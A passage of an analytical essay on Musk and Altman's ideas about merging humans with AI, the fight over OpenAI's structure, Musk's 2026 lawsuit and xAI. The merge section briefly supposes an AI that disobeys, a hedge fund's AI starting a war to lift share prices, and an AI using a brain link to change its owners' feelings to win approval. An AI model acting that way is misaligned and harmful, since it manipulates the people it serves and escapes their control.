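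The 200 bits per second measure how much the implant could detect about the tones a sheep was hearing. The sheep did not choose the tones, and hearing belongs to the fast, sensory side of the brain. Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second measure how fast people make choices, so both figures can be right. Paradromics' *Think Fast* puts the company's implant at more than 20 times the speed first reported for Neuralink's, but that compares sheep hearing sounds with a man moving a cursor. Paradromics concedes that results on its test can't be expected to carry over directly to other uses, but it has shown that the electronics needn't be the bottleneck.

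### Would people be in charge of the merged AI?

Even if an implant carried as much information as Musk hopes, its bandwidth wouldn't determine who is in charge. A person could stop an AI with a single bit if the AI reliably obeyed, just as a judge can send someone to prison with a single word because the police and prison officers obey. If the AI didn't obey, a million bits per second of protest would make no difference.

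A fast link might still help an AI understand what people want. In Musk's example, a hedge fund's AI starts a war to raise the value of the fund's shares. The fund had told the AI too little, and an AI that could read its owners' reactions while planning might detect their horror before it bought anything. Musk made a more modest version of this argument to Fridman in August 2024, when he said that a far higher output rate could better align AI with the collective will of humanity. But the AI would still have to be built to act on those reactions. And if the link could also send signals into the brain, the AI could change how its owners felt about the war to get their approval.

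In the same interview, Musk said that people's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day, and that implants might raise it a thousandfold or even a millionfold. The average is low partly because people sleep, listen and often have nothing to say, and an implant wouldn't give them more to say.

Merged people would also have to compete with AIs that had no human attached. Zheng and Meister point out that contest organisers already slow AIs down to human speed to make StarCraft matches against people fair. If a merged person's AI has to wait for its human, an unattached AI will outpace it, but if it doesn't wait, the human can't control it. Musk came close to accepting this loss of control in July 2019, when he presented Neuralink's work in San Francisco. He said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that with a fast interface they could go along for the ride,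 which is a much weaker promise than solving the control problem.

The word "collectively" is also hard to justify. Even if each person controlled the AI joined to them, a dictator could merge too, and rich people could connect themselves to far larger computers. People would not be controlling AI together, and the world would still need the balance among unequal AIs that Musk assumes when he argues for spreading the technology.

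Merging can prevent a loss of control only if it comes before AGI, which Bostrom thought unlikely. In *Superintelligence* he argues that brain surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and that healthy people can get most of the benefits of a computer by looking at a screen. To make people much better at thinking, engineers would have to build something that did most of what the brain does, and that would already be AGI, so there would be no need to implant it.

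So far the order of events supports him. By the autumn of 2026, anyone could download an open model that could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, while only about thirty people had a Neuralink implant. If that number doubled every year, it would take about 25 years to reach a billion. AI may well speed up implant development, but then people would be relying on powerful AI before they had merged with it.

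In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person who handed over more and more of their thinking to chips would survive a full merger. One popular view, that a person is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking which a computer could continue, faces two problems. A drastic enhancement changes the pattern, and a computer could run two copies of it, which can't both be the original person. If a person is instead a living brain, they end when too little of it is left. Schneider's objection applies only weakly to a first implant, because Musk's proposal adds a layer without removing any of the brain. It becomes more serious as the AI takes over more of the thinking, which is also when the combination would be most able to compete with other AIs.

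### Altman's version of the merge

Altman said little about merging with AI in the interview, but in his December 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he argued that it was probably the best outcome people could hope for. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet, so it would be better for humans and AI to be on one team.

Altman's idea of a merger is looser than Musk's. It could involve electrodes in the brain, but it could also just mean becoming close friends with a chatbot, which needs no extra bandwidth. He thought the merger had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. That example fits poorly with the hope that merging will keep people in control, because devices already direct their users and the companies behind the feeds decide what to show them.

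In January 2026 Altman became Musk's competitor in brain interfaces as well as in AI, when the start-up Merge Labs made its public debut with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* lists Altman among its six co-founders. He is involved in a personal capacity, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces*. OpenAI, which Altman runs, was the largest investor in the round, which valued Merge Labs at $850 million, according to Gülen's (2026) *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round*. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it invested.

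Merge Labs wants to use ultrasound to connect neurons to AI without invasive brain surgery. If that worked, it would remove one of Bostrom's reasons for thinking healthy people won't want an interface. But according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*, the company was still in an early research phase when it launched. Neuralink had by then been working on its implant for nearly ten years.

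## Musk's break with OpenAI, measured against the interview

In the interview, Musk said that no one company or small group should control advanced AI, that the technology should be widely available, and that OpenAI should be a non-profit that works with urgency because its people believe in the mission. These are three standards for judging what he and Altman did later.

Altman mostly just agreed in the interview, but it is fair to hold him to the first two standards as well, because in December 2015 he had drafted a paragraph for OpenAI's launch which said that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few" and that OpenAI could focus on spreading it as broadly as possible. Even Musk was less attached to the third standard. Three weeks before the launch, he had told Altman that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. Both messages are in *OpenAI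 Email Archives*, as are the emails and texts below unless another source is named.

### Microsoft's offer

On 16 September 2016, the day after the interview appeared, Altman sent Musk the terms of a deal with Microsoft. OpenAI would pay $10 million over three years for computing with a list price of $60 million. At list price, that came to $20 million a year, nearly twice OpenAI's total spending in 2016. In return, OpenAI would try Microsoft's AI software, promote its cloud service to other researchers and announce the partnership at a Microsoft conference. The two sides had signed a confidentiality agreement in March, so they were probably already talking when Altman interviewed Musk.

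Musk replied 33 minutes later that the offer "actually made me feel nauseous". He objected to the clause under which OpenAI would "evangelize" Microsoft's products, and wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time without a contract. Altman said he had reacted the same way and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the clause. Four days later Microsoft offered a version that included no promotion and that either side could cancel at any time. Musk accepted it as long as Microsoft didn't use it in "active messaging".

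Musk was mainly protecting the appearance of OpenAI's independence. In these emails, neither man asked whether a laboratory founded to keep AI out of one company's hands should depend on one of the world's largest companies for its computers. Under Musk's preferred arrangement, OpenAI would have been free to leave, but Microsoft could also have switched off the computers whenever it liked.

### Who would control a for-profit OpenAI

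By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided they needed far more computing power than they had planned. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and that night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

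Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, sent him a summary of Brockman and Sutskever's concerns on 28 August. They were open to his having nearly full control for the first two or three years, but insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

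The talks continued anyway. On 4 September Brockman told Zilis that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 per cent of the equity. OpenAI (2024) attributes this message to Zilis, but Brockman was answering her questions in that exchange.

On 13 September, Musk proposed a board to which he would appoint four directors and the ordinary shareholders would elect three, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 and probably to 16, at which point his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. He called that his minimum comfort level, and added that if everyone else on the board was truly against him and the other founders, "we should probably lose".

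Musk's four seats would have been a majority on a board of seven but not on a board of 16, so the plan would have met the first standard if the board had grown as he expected. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Once Musk had filled his four seats, his directors could have kept the board at seven for as long as he wanted. The other founders could also have blocked new members, but that would only have preserved his majority.

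On 15 September 2017, exactly a year after the interview appeared, Musk's wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as the proposed new OpenAI. It was a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose.

Five days later Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, they wrote, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive while saying he hated the job. They reminded him that he feared an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and argued against setting up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

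They had doubts about Altman too. They didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, since his reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years distract them from the question of control.

The letter is better evidence than anything OpenAI has published about Musk since he became a competitor. The two people who wrote it still wanted to work with him, and offered to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire. They were bargaining, but they also raised the same objection to Musk's plan that he had raised about Google in private and about any small group in the interview.

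Musk replied in nine minutes: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He wrote that they could leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, but that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it, and that they knew they would have to guarantee they wouldn't leave to do something else.

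### Half a day most weeks

In Altman's transcript, Musk says that he spends "basically half a day" at OpenAI most weeks and handles some other OpenAI business between visits. The emails neither confirm nor refute this for 2016, though his quick replies about the Microsoft deal show he was paying attention. He was evidently still visiting in June 2017, when Sutskever began sending him updates every two weeks, partly to help the laboratory "make greater use from your visits".

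By August 2017 Musk's colleagues no longer knew how much time to expect from him, and they asked through Zilis whether he meant an hour a week, ten hours or something in between. They would accept less time if he also took less control, but wanted more time if he took more. She thought 5 to 10 hours a week would satisfy them if he had nearly full control. His 2016 schedule of half a day a week, or four to five hours, would have put him at or just below the bottom of that range.

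On 31 January 2018 Musk admitted that he'd had "trouble engaging with OpenAI in recent months", because he was unhappy with how the others had managed it. He said that either they would fix things and he would become much more involved, or his involvement would drop to nearly nothing and he would say so publicly, because he did not want people to have a false impression of how much influence he had and how much time he gave. For at least those months, a viewer who relied on the interview would have overestimated his role.

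### Tesla and Musk's departure

Musk's other solution was to join OpenAI to Tesla. In the January 2018 email in which he warned Musk about open research, Karpathy also suggested that OpenAI could use Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla build self-driving cars, and sales of the cars would pay for AI research on Google's scale. When Musk forwarded the email, he added that Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", though the chance of success was small.

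The plan had a serious financial argument for it, but it met none of the interview's three standards. OpenAI would have become part of Tesla, which Musk ran, its work would have served Tesla's products first, and it would no longer have been a non-profit. In September, when discussing whether Tesla should buy a chip company for OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman had already objected that Tesla had a duty to maximise shareholder returns. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk had also asked the laboratory in early 2017 to send a team to help fix Tesla's driver-assistance system, which led to his hiring Karpathy.

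OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk held a goodbye meeting with them on 20 February 2018. At the meeting, according to OpenAI, he supported their plan to raise billions and said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. In late March, Zilis reminded him that he was technically still on the board and should send Altman a one-line resignation, backdated to 20 February.

The split was friendly at first. In April Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, a public statement of its principles, which said that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Musk answered "Sounds fine", much as he had answered "Yup" to Sutskever in 2016. In December, though, he told OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change it had zero chance of mattering next to Google, and that they should raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

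### From the capped-profit company to "bait and switch"

OpenAI's leaders followed the second half of that advice. In March 2019 they announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit's board. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

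Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement five days earlier. It said OpenAI would concentrate on developing new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI. Musk did not object to the structure. His one request, on the day of the announcement, was that Altman make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company.

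Musk objected in October 2022, after learning that OpenAI's valuation had reached $20 billion. He told Altman that he had provided nearly all of its early funding and said, "This is a bait and switch." Altman agreed that "this feels bad", but replied that OpenAI had needed too much capital to keep its old structure. He said he had offered Musk equity when the company was set up and was still happy to give it to him. He added that he had none himself.

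Much had changed since Musk read the 2019 draft, so his silence then doesn't prove he would have accepted everything OpenAI did later. Still, he had known for more than three years that it had a for-profit arm with outside investors, and that knowledge became important when he sued OpenAI.

### The lawsuits and the 2026 trial

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court on 29 February 2024, withdrew the case in June, and sued again in federal court on 5 August. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit, finding that Musk "has not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits", according to Fortune (2025). She offered an early trial instead. In January 2026 she called the evidence on his main claim unclear but let a jury hear it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With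 Musk*.

By the time of the trial Musk had two main claims left: breach of charitable trust, meaning that the defendants had misused money he gave for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that they had made gains it would be unfair to let them keep. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury's verdict would be only advisory and the judge would make the final decision. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and make the defendants give up as much as $134 billion. In April 2026 he asked the court to award that money to OpenAI's charity.

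The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims the same day. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

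OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk took place before 2021, according to The American Bazaar. The 2019 announcement fits that argument, because Musk saw it in advance and sued nearly five years later. Musk needed the harm to have happened later, and his "bait and switch" message is consistent with that.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Public reports don't make clear whether he has. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) describes a July appeal in a separate case. In that case, xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of its former engineers to steal secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's antitrust claims could still lead to a second phase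 of the main case, but Swift (2026) reported that they would be hard to prove after three weeks of testimony about how fiercely AI companies compete.

It is unclear from press coverage whether the 2016 interview was among the hundreds of pieces of evidence the lawyers presented to the jury. The trial did not settle the interview's main concern, since the judge ruled that existential risk was outside its scope.

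### Did OpenAI's leaders take a charity from Musk?

Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes Musk as saying that Altman and Brockman "did in fact enrich themselves by stealing a charity". Musk's best evidence comes from Brockman's private journal. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. He also expected Musk to say, correctly, that the others hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit.

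OpenAI argues that Musk agreed to a for-profit and left because the others refused to let him control it. It has published notes of a September 2017 call in which he discusses turning the non-profit into "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" in the form of a company. He wanted the non-profit to continue "in some form". OpenAI says that in his journal, Brockman was considering whether to accept Musk's demand for a commitment to the non-profit. Brockman thought accepting it and then converting a few months later would be a lie, so he and Sutskever never accepted.

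OpenAI is right that Musk had no objection in principle to a for-profit. He discussed one, planned its board and registered a company for it. But that doesn't show that the others could fairly build one without him from a charity he had largely funded, and doing so troubled Brockman. Musk also had some reason to think they were staying with the non-profit, because Zilis had told him so in September. The journal is evidence that Brockman was less than open with him that autumn. It doesn't show that he and Altman had planned a fraud from the start, and the emails from 2015 and 2016 don't suggest one.

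### OpenAI and xAI in 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Musk had chosen for it eight years earlier. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent and Microsoft held 27 per cent. In January 2026 OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so a charity still formally controls the company.

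The non-profit's power is harder to judge in practice. Its board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within a week and most of the directors who had removed him left. Musk's lawyers cited the dismissal at trial to argue that even OpenAI's own board hadn't trusted Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI has more checks on its leader than Musk's 2017 plan would have guaranteed, but a small group still controls some of the world's most advanced AI.

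Musk started xAI on 9 March 2023, also as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, which Musk runs. By his own first standard, xAI does worse than OpenAI because no charity oversees it and it has no counterpart to the OpenAI founders who refused him control in 2017.

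OpenAI and xAI both offer their models to the public but keep the best ones closed. xAI has done somewhat more to release its main models. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk first sued, and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, about a year after Grok 2 became available. That same month, OpenAI released two open language models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019, but they were separate from the ones behind ChatGPT. The best open models are only a few months behind the frontier, so by the time a company releases a year-old model, people can usually download a better one from another company. xAI also benefited from OpenAI's closed models, which Musk said at trial it had "partly" used to train Grok.

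### Musk on slowing down

On 22 March 2023, thirteen days after starting xAI, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI points out that it alone had a system at that level, so the pause would in effect have applied only to OpenAI. That was true at the time, although the pause would also have applied to any company that caught up. It would have hardly affected xAI, which had no model yet and could have used the time to build one.

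In September 2026, Musk backed a call for a slowdown from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as Axios reported that December in *AI leaders beg*. His support is harder to explain as a move against a rival, because Altman and Hassabis backed the call too. It also fits poorly with what Musk told Altman in 2016. He praised OpenAI for its urgency and wanted advanced AI in as many hands as possible, but a slowdown is much easier to agree on and enforce when only a few companies can build advanced AI.
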